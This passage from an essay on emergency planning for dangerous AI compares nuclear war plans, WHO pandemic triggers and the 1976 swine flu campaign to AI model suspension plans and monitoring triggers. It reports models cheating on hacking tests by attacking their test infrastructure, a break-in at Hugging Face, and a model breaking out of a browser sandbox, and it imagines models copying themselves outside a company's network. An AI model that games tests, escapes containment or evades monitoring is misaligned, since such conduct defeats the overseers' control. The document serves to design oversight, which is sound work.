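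AI companies can get stuck with a single script for similar reasons. The June 2026 order to Anthropic described cutting off only foreign nationals, but the company's systems could only carry out a full suspension. A policy team can easily write "restrict high-risk use" in a plan without learning that the engineers can only shut off everything. Someone outside the engineering team should compare the written options with the actual controls, as Miller's team did with the targets.

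### The case against more options

Lemnitzer had a serious argument for keeping options few. He warned Kennedy that too many would cause confusion and make success less certain under the worst conditions. A president might have only minutes to choose, and crews might receive a damaged or incomplete order. Each extra option is another that somebody can select by mistake, and it leaves less time to rehearse the others.

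Even Burke, who wanted more flexibility, opposed an Army proposal to extend the plan beyond the first strike. He expected so much confusion afterwards that local commanders would have to take over. In the planning manual's terms, he thought the staff couldn't usefully write a detailed sequel. He may well have been right, since nobody could know which forces and headquarters would survive.

Another objection, specific to limited nuclear options, was that a president who would never order the destruction of a whole country might be willing to fire ten weapons. If the enemy retaliated, the smaller option would have started the war that the larger one was meant to deter. Supporters replied that a threat to destroy everything over a minor attack deters less because it isn't believable. No country has tested either theory in a nuclear war, but the 1983 war game Proud Prophet, in which limited strikes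 escalated to general war, gave the critics some support. Studies by the Natural Resources Defense Council also found that even a precise attack on Russian nuclear forces would kill many civilians through fallout.

A lower barrier to action is less of a concern for AI, because suspending a model costs money and annoys customers but doesn't kill people as a nuclear strike does. It's often good if a smaller option makes leaders more willing to act. The greater danger is that they choose the mildest measure and wait to see whether it works. If a company tries three partial restrictions in turn, for twelve hours each, it won't reach a full suspension for a day and a half. During that time the model could copy itself or break into other systems.

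One way around this is to start with the stronger measure and use the options to adjust it afterwards. People then have only one action to remember in the first hour and can deal with complications once the model has stopped acting. This suits a suspension that the company can reverse, but it would be a poor rule for deleting a model's weights or shutting down a system that a hospital relies on.

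### The developer's option table

The invented developer follows this approach and keeps the full suspension as its base plan. Its staff spend a morning playing through the plan to look for situations where it would be the wrong response or not enough. They find eleven, develop three as branches, add two sequels, and write a few lines about each of the others.

| Part of the plan | Decision point | Information needed | Action |
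|---|---|---|---|
| **Base plan** | Is the model too dangerous to run as usual? | Test results and records of the model's actions | Suspend training, testing and tool use |
| **Branch A: the model is already outside the company's network** | Could a copy be running on computers the company doesn't control? | Records of outgoing data and reports from cloud companies | Keep the suspension, block the route out, and ask the government and cloud companies to find and stop the copy |
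| **Branch B: the evidence is disputed** | Do the reviewers still disagree after their first look? | A second team's repeat of the test | Keep training and tools off, but allow tests on an isolated machine to settle the dispute |
| **Branch C: a rival continues** | Is a rival still training or releasing a comparable model? | Public releases and direct contact with the rival | Keep the suspension, and give the rival and the government the evidence of danger |
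| **Sequel 1: safe restart** | Has the company found and fixed the cause? | An explanation of the failure and a pass on the tests that revealed it | Restart in stages, with tool use last |
| **Sequel 2: permanent withdrawal** | Have the attempted fixes failed? | Results of each attempt and an outside review | End use of the model, secure its weights and move customers to another one |

The plan's first assumption is that the company controls every copy. Branch A gives the staff something to do if that turns out to be false, but most of its steps depend on organizations that haven't yet agreed to help.

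Branch B revealed an unexpected problem with the base plan, which stops all testing. That is sensible if a test might set off an attack, but it also prevents anyone from gathering the evidence needed to settle a disagreement. The company might be left with a suspended model and two groups of researchers repeating the same arguments, so the engineers have to prepare an isolated test machine in advance.

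Branch C is mostly meant to stop the leadership from restarting because a rival has made progress. That progress would put them under heavy pressure, but it would be no evidence of whether their own model was safe. The staff think this will be easier to explain now than on the day a competitor announces a new product.

More than one branch can apply at once. Each of the three branches can be active or inactive, which gives eight combinations, and the staff don't want to write eight plans. They agree instead that if the model might be outside the network, they will carry out Branch A before the others, because a copy may become harder to find with every hour.

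## Setting the triggers that start a plan

A plan with good options can go unused while an emergency grows unless triggers oblige someone to consult it. The World Health Organization (WHO) has long experience with triggers because it has to tell almost 200 countries when a disease needs an international response. In 2009 it had two alarm systems, one for influenza and one for any threat to health, and each had its own problems.

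### The pandemic phases

WHO tracked new influenza viruses through six phases. Phases 1 to 3 covered viruses that circulated mainly in animals and only occasionally infected people. Phase 4 meant WHO had verified that a virus of animal origin was spreading between people well enough to cause community outbreaks, according to the definitions reproduced by the University of Pittsburgh. Phase 5 required spread in at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions. Phase 6, the pandemic phase, also required community outbreaks in a country in another region.

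In response to a new H1N1 virus, swine flu, WHO moved to phase 4 on April 27, 2009, and to phase 5 two days later. School outbreaks in Japan in May persuaded many experts that the virus already met the test for phase 6, the last phase, but several governments asked WHO to hold off because the disease seemed mild. WHO declared phase 6 on June 11, six weeks after phase 5, when 74 countries had reported cases.

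The same day, WHO rated the pandemic's severity as moderate because most people were recovering without medical care (WHO explanation reprinted in China Daily, *What is phase 6?*, 2009). A WHO regional director had to explain that phase 6 "is not a sign the disease has grown more dangerous" (Scoop, *"The world should stay on its toes," says WHO*, 2009).

There was a good reason to leave severity out of the definition, because it is harder to establish early in an outbreak than spread. Laboratories can confirm within days that the same virus is spreading in two countries, but the death rate depends on the numbers of deaths and infections, which are both uncertain at first. Suppose 1,000 people catch a virus and 10 of them die, a rate of 1%. If doctors have found only the 100 sickest, including all 10 who died, the rate looks like 10%. The estimate can also be too low, because some patients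 who will die are still alive. PAHO's *Facts About the Definition of the Pandemic Influenza (H1N1) 2009*, from WHO's regional office for the Americas, calls severity an important consideration but confirms that it was not part of the definition.

Governments had tied actions to the phases. Some had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, so a finding about geographic spread committed them to a costly and later controversial response. In March 2011, a review committee called on WHO to simplify its definition of a pandemic and to assess severity. WHO's 2013 system had four phases (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition), and Medical Xpress (2013) reported that a pandemic now meant simply a period of global spread of a new subtype of human influenza.

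WHO's 2013 guidance, quoted in ASSET's *Pandemic (influenza)*, also "clearly uncoupled" the global phases from national decisions. Countries should assess their own risk and scale their response to the actual severity, according to WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness*. This fixed a mistake, but the phases now describe a pandemic without requiring anyone to act, so each government has to write its own triggers.

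### How WHO declares an international emergency

The other system leads to a PHEIC, a public health emergency of international concern. It starts with a short questionnaire in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, which are legally binding rules on reporting and responding to health threats. Countries must always report certain diseases, such as smallpox and SARS. For other worrying events, officials answer four questions:

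- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The threshold is low because a notification doesn't commit anyone to emergency measures.

The Director-General then normally convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The committee advises on whether the event is extraordinary, puts other countries at risk through international spread, and may need a coordinated international response. The Director-General makes the final decision and can reject the advice. A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, such as those on screening travelers. They expire after three months unless WHO extends them, and countries have no legal duty to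 follow them.

| Emergency | Starting point | Declaration | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | WHO reports the outbreak, March 23, 2014 | August 8, 2014 | 138 days |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | Government declares the outbreak, August 1, 2018 | July 17, 2019 | 350 days |
| COVID-19 | WHO learns of cases in Wuhan, December 31, 2019 | January 30, 2020 | 30 days |
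| Mpox, many countries | The UK reports a cluster, May 13, 2022 | July 23, 2022 | 71 days |
| Mpox, DRC and neighbors | First known cases of a new strain, September 2023 | August 14, 2024 | About 11 months |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | Government declares the outbreak, May 15, 2026 | May 17, 2026 | 2 days |

These delays aren't strictly comparable, because the starting points differ. In 2014 WHO didn't convene its committee until August. In 2018 and 2019 the committee met early enough but advised against a declaration three times. After the third meeting, its acting chair said there was little to gain from declaring an emergency and potentially a lot to lose, since other countries might cut off trade and travel. That may have been a sensible prediction, but it mixed the question of whether there was an emergency with whether announcing one would help.

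The committee was split over COVID-19 when it met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, didn't declare an emergency. By the time he did, a week later, the number of confirmed cases had risen from about 580 to 7,800, partly because China was testing more people. In July 2022 nine committee members opposed a declaration on mpox and six supported it, but Tedros declared one. Two years later, when a new strain of mpox had spread from the DRC to its neighbors, the committee agreed to a declaration at its first meeting.

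In May 2026 Tedros went further and declared an Ebola emergency before the committee had met, which no Director-General had done before. The regulations allow this if the affected countries agree. The DRC's Ituri province had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two travelers with no apparent link to each other had fallen ill in Uganda's capital. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) concluded that the outbreak was potentially much larger than reported, and Tedros treated the lack of a good estimate as a reason to act quickly, which the British planners before COVID-19 had not done.

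The committee agreed with him two days later. But the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected the outbreak, as Tedros acknowledged in remarks published by WHO (2026), so the two-day delay in the table makes the alarm look faster than it was. The alarm also didn't stop the epidemic. By November 17 the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). This kind of Ebola had no approved vaccine or treatment, and Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* described attacks on health workers and months of unpaid wages. A later alarm might have been worse, but a trigger helps only if people can carry out the response it starts.

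### One alarm or several levels

Critics of the PHEIC object that it has only two settings. In January 2020, several committee members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because the choice was all or nothing. The committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level, an idea Tedros has compared to a traffic light. WHO has also applied the same label to events as different as COVID-19 and the slow return of polio, so governments can't judge from the label how serious an emergency is.

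Defenders of a single alarm reply that it is easier to understand, and that a middle level would tempt a divided committee to choose it. Governments could then treat the middle level as permission to wait. Many did little in February 2020 even though WHO had already issued its only available alarm. A committee that reviewed the health regulations after COVID-19 proposed a separate notice for events below the PHEIC threshold, rather than different grades of PHEIC.

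A plan can also match its actions to different levels of risk without having several levels of alarm. WHO's temporary recommendations of May 2026 did this. *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives the DRC and Uganda detailed instructions on finding and isolating cases. It advises neighboring countries to prepare laboratories and response teams, and the rest of the world mainly to inform travelers and be ready to detect arriving cases. It advises all countries against closing borders to travelers from the affected countries.

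This is the defenders' best argument, because a country far from an outbreak needs a different response from a country in the middle of it, however WHO classifies the event.

In June 2024 WHO's members added a level above the PHEIC rather than below it. This level, a "pandemic emergency", is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely in many countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. The disease must also require rapid international action across whole governments and societies. The "high risk" wording lets WHO act on a forecast, whereas phase 6 required outbreaks that had already happened.

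The amendments took effect in September 2025, except in the countries that rejected them, including the United States and Italy. WHO judged that the 2026 Ebola epidemic did not qualify as a pandemic emergency. The new pandemic emergency level might draw more attention to a future pandemic like COVID-19, but it wouldn't have helped the committee of January 2020, whose members were hesitating over whether to declare the lower level.

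### Choices in designing a trigger

A measured trigger is harder to dismiss than a judgment. It also helps people cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players contributed much less when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold was. But a measurement covers only what its designers thought of, and governments still argued about phase 6. The health regulations sensibly combine the two approaches. Simple questions determine when a country must report, and experts then judge what the report means.

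Designers also have to decide how strong the evidence must be to start a plan. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it could complete at least half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind, and tests it on 20 of them. Using a standard 95% confidence interval, 15 successes would show that the model meets that threshold, but with as few as six, the developer couldn't rule that out. With 200 tasks, those numbers become 114 and 87. More testing shrinks the uncertain range from 30–70% to roughly 43–57%, but it takes time, and the developer has to decide what to do with the model in the meantime.

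An automatic trigger saves time and resists pressure, but it will sometimes fire by mistake, so it works best for actions that are quick to reverse. If the action is expensive or hard to undo, the trigger should usually require someone to decide by a deadline, and the plan should state what happens if they don't. Lawmakers face the same choice in pending proposals for emergency powers over AI.

The 2009 vaccine contracts also show why each action needs its own trigger. Early spread was a good reason to begin making a vaccine, but governments could have waited for evidence of how severe the disease was before buying a dose for everyone.

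### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

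Automated tests have preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a capability level, but the final finding rests on a judgment of all the evidence. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework, found the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high.

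If a model reached Critical, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, was at the Critical level, based on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company described pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored its use as an agent, and arranged tests with government agencies and outside safety organizations.

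OpenAI was also responding at the time to a July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. It had paused some training for two weeks, mainly because of that incident. Astra played no part in it, so the pause should not be credited to the Critical threshold. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, on hold until August 28.

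By September 1 OpenAI had enough evidence to classify Astra as its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks on known software flaws, but the company worried that the model had seen some answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests it also broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system.

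This stronger finding didn't lead to another halt. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced the designation and concluded that the new safeguards were sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber functions limited at first to a small group of testers. The release followed on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The early trigger was useful, even though the uncertain finding slowed development and the firm one came with a release. If OpenAI had waited for the evidence of September 1, it might have worked with Astra under looser controls for another 25 days.

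The response was less ready than the trigger. "Halt further development" became a pause on work that didn't meet controls OpenAI was still putting in place. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on August 18. OpenAI chose its safeguards after the alarm and judged for itself that they were enough, though it could reasonably argue that specifying them removed the need for a complete halt. Mengesha wants developers to disclose both the signal and how they turn it into an action. This case supports him, because outsiders knew the threshold in advance but couldn't have predicted what OpenAI would do when a model reached it.

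Just as the pandemic phases did not measure severity, a capability threshold measures what a model can do but not what it tends to do. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. These are the company's own tests, but they suggest that the more capable model may be the better behaved one. The Hugging Face break-in, meanwhile, happened before OpenAI had designated any model as Critical.

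OpenAI therefore has a separate trigger for behavior, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because doubt leads to a pause instead of a longer discussion, but OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Similar checks on the released model can also stop legitimate work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

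### The developer's triggers

Staff at the invented developer first consider suspending the whole model whenever the monitoring system raises an alert. The company runs 2,000 tasks that use tools each day. If the system wrongly flags one in 1,000, they would suspend the model twice a day, and somebody would soon turn the alerts off. They decide that software should stop only the affected task, and that people should have half an hour to rule out a more serious problem.

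| Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|
| Monitoring flags an attempt by the model to enter a system it has no permission to use | Software stops that task at once. Unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the full suspension starts |
| On 20 new hacking tasks, the model completes at least six | Staff pause all work that lacks stricter controls and test the model on more tasks. A decision on full suspension is due within 24 hours |
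| On the same tasks, the model completes at least 15 | The full suspension starts, unless stricter controls already cover every use of the model |
| Records or an outside report suggest that a copy is running elsewhere | The full suspension and Branch A start together |
| Two senior researchers from different teams state in writing that the model is too dangerous to run as usual | A decision on full suspension is due within 24 hours, even without a test result |

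The staff argue longest about the last trigger, which a few people could abuse to delay a release they dislike. They keep it because the other triggers cover only dangers that someone has already imagined, and because it requires a decision but leaves the outcome open. They also write down the stricter controls, so nobody has to invent them after a bad test result.

The first trigger depends on the separate alert-sorting system, which the engineers haven't finished. Until they do, the model helps sort alerts about itself. The table also sets deadlines for decisions without naming anyone to make them.

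## Acting on an uncertain alarm

Even a well-designed trigger fires on incomplete evidence, so someone has to decide how much to do before the facts are known. A false alarm is a large response to an event that turns out much milder than the one the response was designed for. The best-documented case is the American swine flu campaign of 1976, when the government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a pandemic that never came.

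### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In January 1976, many recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training center in New Jersey, came down with respiratory infections. One refused to go to the hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On February 12, the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in samples from him and three others. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and that nobody under 50 had antibodies to it.

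Investigators found 13 men who had been ill with the virus, and blood tests suggested that it had infected many more. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that the next health secretary commissioned from two Harvard professors, puts the number at up to 500. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts it at more than 200. David Sencer was the director of the CDC at the time, and Donald Millar ran the campaign there. Searches in the rest of New Jersey, at other Army camps and abroad found no further spread.

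The CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on March 10. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but they never compared their numbers. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point they should stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

Three days later Sencer finished a memo that recommended buying vaccine for the whole population and giving it within three months. He called the situation "go or no go". Manufacturers did need a quick decision, because they grew the vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs. They had just finished that year's flu vaccine and would normally have slaughtered the roosters.

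Officials described the danger in stronger terms as the news moved up the government. Sencer's memo warned of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. David Mathews, the health secretary, then told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". One of President Ford's advisers thought the memo would leak if Ford rejected it, and described it as a gun to their heads. On March 24 Ford asked a room full of scientists whether anyone objected. No one spoke, though one of the experts later regretted keeping quiet. Ford announced that the government would buy enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child".

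The manufacturers' insurers then refused to cover the vaccine. They worried less about its medical risks than about the cost of fighting a huge number of claims, many of them baseless. While the two sides argued, Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed since March. Nobody had found a new case for months, and most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely. But Cooper had always described the probability as "unknown", so he had no estimate to lower. He told Ford that nothing had changed, and Ford carried on.

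In early August an unidentified disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. The CDC ruled out swine flu within days, but the scare helped a stalled bill through Congress. Under the bill, anyone harmed by the vaccine would claim against the federal government instead of the manufacturers.

Vaccination began on October 1. Ten days later, three people over 70 died shortly after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programs. Millar explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some would inevitably die just after a flu shot. Neustadt and Fineberg think he should have published that figure before the campaign started. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, and the states soon began to resume vaccination.

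In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis. Other cases followed in several states, and the government suspended the campaign on December 16, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. They seemed to be about 11 times as likely to develop the syndrome as unvaccinated people, but the extra risk was only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying about 1 in 2 million. For 40 million people, that is about 380 extra cases and 20 deaths.

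### Two decisions treated as one

Neustadt and Fineberg list several causes of the trouble, including overconfident experts and officials who saw a chance to promote preventive medicine. Their most useful criticism is that Sencer combined two decisions. The government had to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine, but it had months to decide whether to give it to anyone. Tying the second decision to the first one's deadline gave Sencer a tactical advantage, but it left everyone from him to the president only two weeks to think about vaccinating the entire country.

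In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their book, they suggest that Sencer could have made the start of vaccination depend on a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They would also have had officials answer a version of Alexander's question in advance by saying what evidence would make them change course, and to what. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office also wanted the program reviewed at set points. Sencer replied that officials had already reviewed it three times. But in June and July the officials had no list of their original assumptions to check. Two of those assumptions, that one dose per person would be enough and that no liability law would be needed, had turned out to be doubtful or wrong.

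The CDC had reasons not to wait. A vaccinated person needs two weeks to develop immunity, while an infected one falls ill within days and can meanwhile board a plane. Clinics would also need time to start up. Leading skeptics in the states claimed afterward, when nobody could test it, that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a second outbreak.

Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar still believed that when lives are at stake it is "better to err on the side of overreaction". They pointed out that the campaign cost only $137 million, and that its monitoring was good enough to detect a very rare side effect. If swine flu had spread, protection against it would have far outweighed the small risk of paralysis. They partly blamed Ford's personal involvement, which made the program look political and made it harder to stop.

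Their account is less convincing where they say the CDC deliberately played down the memory of 1918, because the second fact listed in Sencer's memo was the number of Americans who died in that pandemic. They do accept that the central decision, to begin vaccinating, is open to serious question. Neustadt and Fineberg don't object to making the vaccine. The remaining dispute is over whether 40 million people should have received it before anyone found a second outbreak.

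### How small a chance is enough

A simple rule from decision theory helps with this. Write C for the cost of acting, L for the loss that acting would avoid if the event happens, and p for the probability of the event. Acting costs C either way, while doing nothing costs p × L on average. It is therefore worth acting when:

p > C / L

Suppose a campaign vaccinates 40 million people and the side effects kill 20 of them. Without the vaccine, a fairly mild pandemic would kill one in 10,000 of them, or 4,000, and the vaccine would prevent 70% of those deaths, or 2,800. Vaccinating is therefore expected to save more lives than it takes if the chance of a pandemic is above 20 / 2,800, or about 0.7%. This counts only deaths, and the pandemic figures are invented. Even the most skeptical of Sencer's advisers thought the chance was about 2%, so on these numbers Sencer was right that a small chance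 can justify a large response.

However, this compares vaccinating now with never vaccinating. Alexander had suggested stockpiling the vaccine and waiting. If waiting for a second outbreak would lose a tenth of the protection, the late campaign would still prevent 2,520 deaths, and its side effects would kill people only if the pandemic came. The average number of lives saved is then:

- **Vaccinate now:** 2,800p − 20
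- **Wait for a second outbreak:** (2,520 − 20)p = 2,500p

Vaccinating now is better only if p is above 6.7%, and the advisers' estimates ranged from 2% to 20%. If waiting would lose half the protection, the threshold falls to 1.4%, and all the advisers should have favored starting at once. So the choice depended heavily on how fast the country could vaccinate. Sencer and his staff had discussed this question the day before the committee met and dismissed stockpiling, but the committee never examined it.

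Stockpiling vaccine is a cheap first stage that officials can reverse, since they can discard unused doses but can't undo vaccinations. The same approach works for AI. Suppose suspending a model costs a company $20 million and would avoid a $400 million loss if the model is dangerous. The company should suspend it if the chance of danger is above 5%.

Now suppose the company can spend $1 million to block the model's tools for a day while staff investigate. If they find that the danger is real, they go on to the full suspension. Some harm gets through in the meantime, so the suspension avoids only $320 million. Starting with this stage is worthwhile if:

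p × (320 − 20) > 1, or p > 0.33%

The first stage lowers the threshold for acting from one in 20 to one in 300. But suspending the model immediately gains 400p − 20 on average, against 300p − 1 for the staged approach, so the company should suspend it immediately when p is above 19%.

| Chance that the danger is real | Best response in this example |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33% | Carry on and keep watching |
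| 0.33% to 19% | Block the tools, investigate and then decide |
| Above 19% | Suspend the model at once |

These figures assume the investigation gives the right answer. If it misses half of real dangers, the first stage is worthwhile only above 0.67%, and full suspension is better above 7.6%. A company that isn't good at investigating its own models should therefore be quicker to suspend them completely.

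### A real pandemic that looked like a false alarm

Governments faced a similar choice in 2009, when a different swine flu virus spread around the world. They could either order vaccine early or wait behind other countries. France ordered 94 million doses, assuming each person would need two, but one was enough for most people. Fewer than six million people in France got vaccinated, and in January 2010 the government canceled 50 million of the doses.

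During the 2009 flu pandemic, the United Kingdom had vaccine contracts with two manufacturers. The Baxter contract had a break clause, which let the government stop buying, but the GlaxoSmithKline contract did not. In her official review of the British response (2010), Deirdre Hine reported 457 deaths and a cost of about £1.2 billion, but still judged the response proportionate. Like a stockpile, a break clause has an upfront cost, but it lets a government order early without committing to the whole purchase.

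Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor who chaired the health committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, accused drug companies of having influenced WHO to declare a false pandemic. In a BMJ investigation published in June 2010, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported that experts who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on stockpiling antiviral drugs had taken money from companies that made such drugs, and that WHO had not disclosed this in the guidance. The same month, the parliamentary assembly criticized WHO and national governments for wasting public money and for a lack of transparency. WHO had also kept the names of its Emergency Committee members secret, supposedly to protect them from outside pressure.

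The committee that reviewed WHO's response for the International Health Regulations reported in 2011. Its chairman, Harvey Fineberg, had co-written the 1976 study. The committee found no evidence of malfeasance, but it criticized the secrecy and WHO's handling of conflicts of interest, and concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. These findings are compatible with the BMJ's evidence, since an undisclosed payment is a serious failing even if it didn't change anyone's advice. Phase 6 measured spread and not severity, which gave critics another reason to think that WHO had exaggerated.

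Later research made the pandemic look less trivial. Laboratories had confirmed only about 18,500 deaths, but most people who die of influenza are never tested. Dawood and colleagues (2012), in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, estimated that the virus killed about 284,500 people in its first year (range 151,700 to 575,400). Around 80% of them were under 65, whereas seasonal influenza mostly kills older people. Even so, the pandemic was far less severe than responders had assumed, so the alarm was false about its severity but not about its arrival.

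### What happened to the French masks

Roselyne Bachelot, the French health minister, faced ridicule and parliamentary inquiries over the unused vaccine. Her ministry had also built a national reserve of more than 1.5 billion face masks. When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, the reserve held about 117 million surgical masks and none of the closer-fitting FFP2 masks that hospital staff needed.

In December 2020, a French Senate inquiry traced much of this decline. In 2013 the government made employers, including hospitals, responsible for buying FFP2 masks for their own staff, and the state stopped replacing its stock as it expired. Tests in 2018 showed that most of the old surgical masks no longer met current standards. Officials had hundreds of millions destroyed and ordered far fewer new ones.

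Many people in France, including Bachelot, have blamed the shrinking of the mask reserve on the reaction to 2009. That is plausible, because a later minister who had watched her humiliation would have been reluctant to request another large emergency purchase. But it is an inference from the order of events. The government was also trying to save money, and officials believed that factories, many of them in China, could supply masks quickly in an emergency. Any of these reasons might have been enough to shrink the reserve, and the records are much clearer about how it shrank than about why.

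### Voters and the fear of crying wolf

Politicians have some reason to think that voters won't reward them for preparing for disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with presidential election results across counties and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

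The study covers only preparation in quiet times. Once an alarm is public, the incentive can reverse, so a government that has spent too little for years may do too much within a week. Mathews thought during the 1976 swine flu alarm that a politician "can't face the electorate later" and explain that a 2% or 5% chance had seemed too small to spend money on. Ford lost the election that November, but Neustadt and Fineberg report that swine flu wasn't much of an issue in the campaign.

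The other common worry is that people will ignore the next warning after a false alarm. Some evidence from tornadoes supports this. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher rate of false warnings. A fairly typical difference in that rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Yet Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that an unnecessary hurricane evacuation had little effect on whether residents of the Carolinas evacuated before the next storm that summer.

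Both results may be right, because the situations differ. Tornado warnings are frequent, and people have minutes to decide with little information. Before a hurricane, they have days to follow the forecast and can understand why a storm turned away. In a laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants used forecasts to decide whether to treat roads for ice. More false alarms reduced compliance somewhat, but giving participants the probability of freezing helped more than modestly reducing false alarms.

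The 1976 vaccination campaign is also mixed evidence. After the Pittsburgh deaths, fewer people told pollsters they planned to get vaccinated, but weekly vaccinations rose from 2.4 million in the week of the scare to 6.4 million a month later, as more states started vaccinating. The fear of crying wolf is a good reason to avoid frequent, unexplained alarms but a weak reason to ignore a rare and serious one, especially if officials announce the odds and the first stage of the response is mild.

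### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures in November 2026 raised the same problem for AI. Microsoft's email service failed on November 12, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration stopped takeoffs across the United States. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had problems on November 16, as did Apple, Marriott and an internal National Security Agency network on November 17. Some people bought generators and emergency supplies, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026).

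Officials soon denied that the outages were a cyberattack, but they disagreed about whether AI played a role. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said he was 98% certain that it wasn't an attack. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reported that he also passed on a theory from someone in the technology industry that AI systems which rewrite code had overwhelmed older systems. Microsoft and the FAA said they had found no sign that AI caused their failures.

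Outside experts were divided too. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), the technology executive T.J. Marlin said pure coincidence was statistically improbable. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, thought a common cause was very unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University asked how companies could exclude a cyberattack if they didn't yet know what had gone wrong.

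Marlin's argument is weaker than it sounds. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Americans sent the tracking site Downdetector nearly six million complaints that week, the most in a year. But there had been only three major outages in 30 days, fewer than the typical five. Unrelated failures sometimes fall in the same week, and people then notice small ones they would otherwise have ignored.

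The technical explanations also differ. Microsoft found a software defect dating from July that had gone unnoticed until a surge in traffic hit servers already short of capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). On December 1, FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that a technician had forced through the installation of a router without realizing that its main fiber-optic line was faulty. This flooded the network with messages. The contractor, L3Harris, emphasized an incompatibility between two types of router, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

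Both explanations are preliminary, but they make it unlikely that an AI system directly caused the two largest failures. AI may still have contributed indirectly. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI now finds security flaws so quickly that organizations have to rush out repairs, which can break things. Such pressure on these systems is plausible, but nobody has shown that it caused any of that week's outages.

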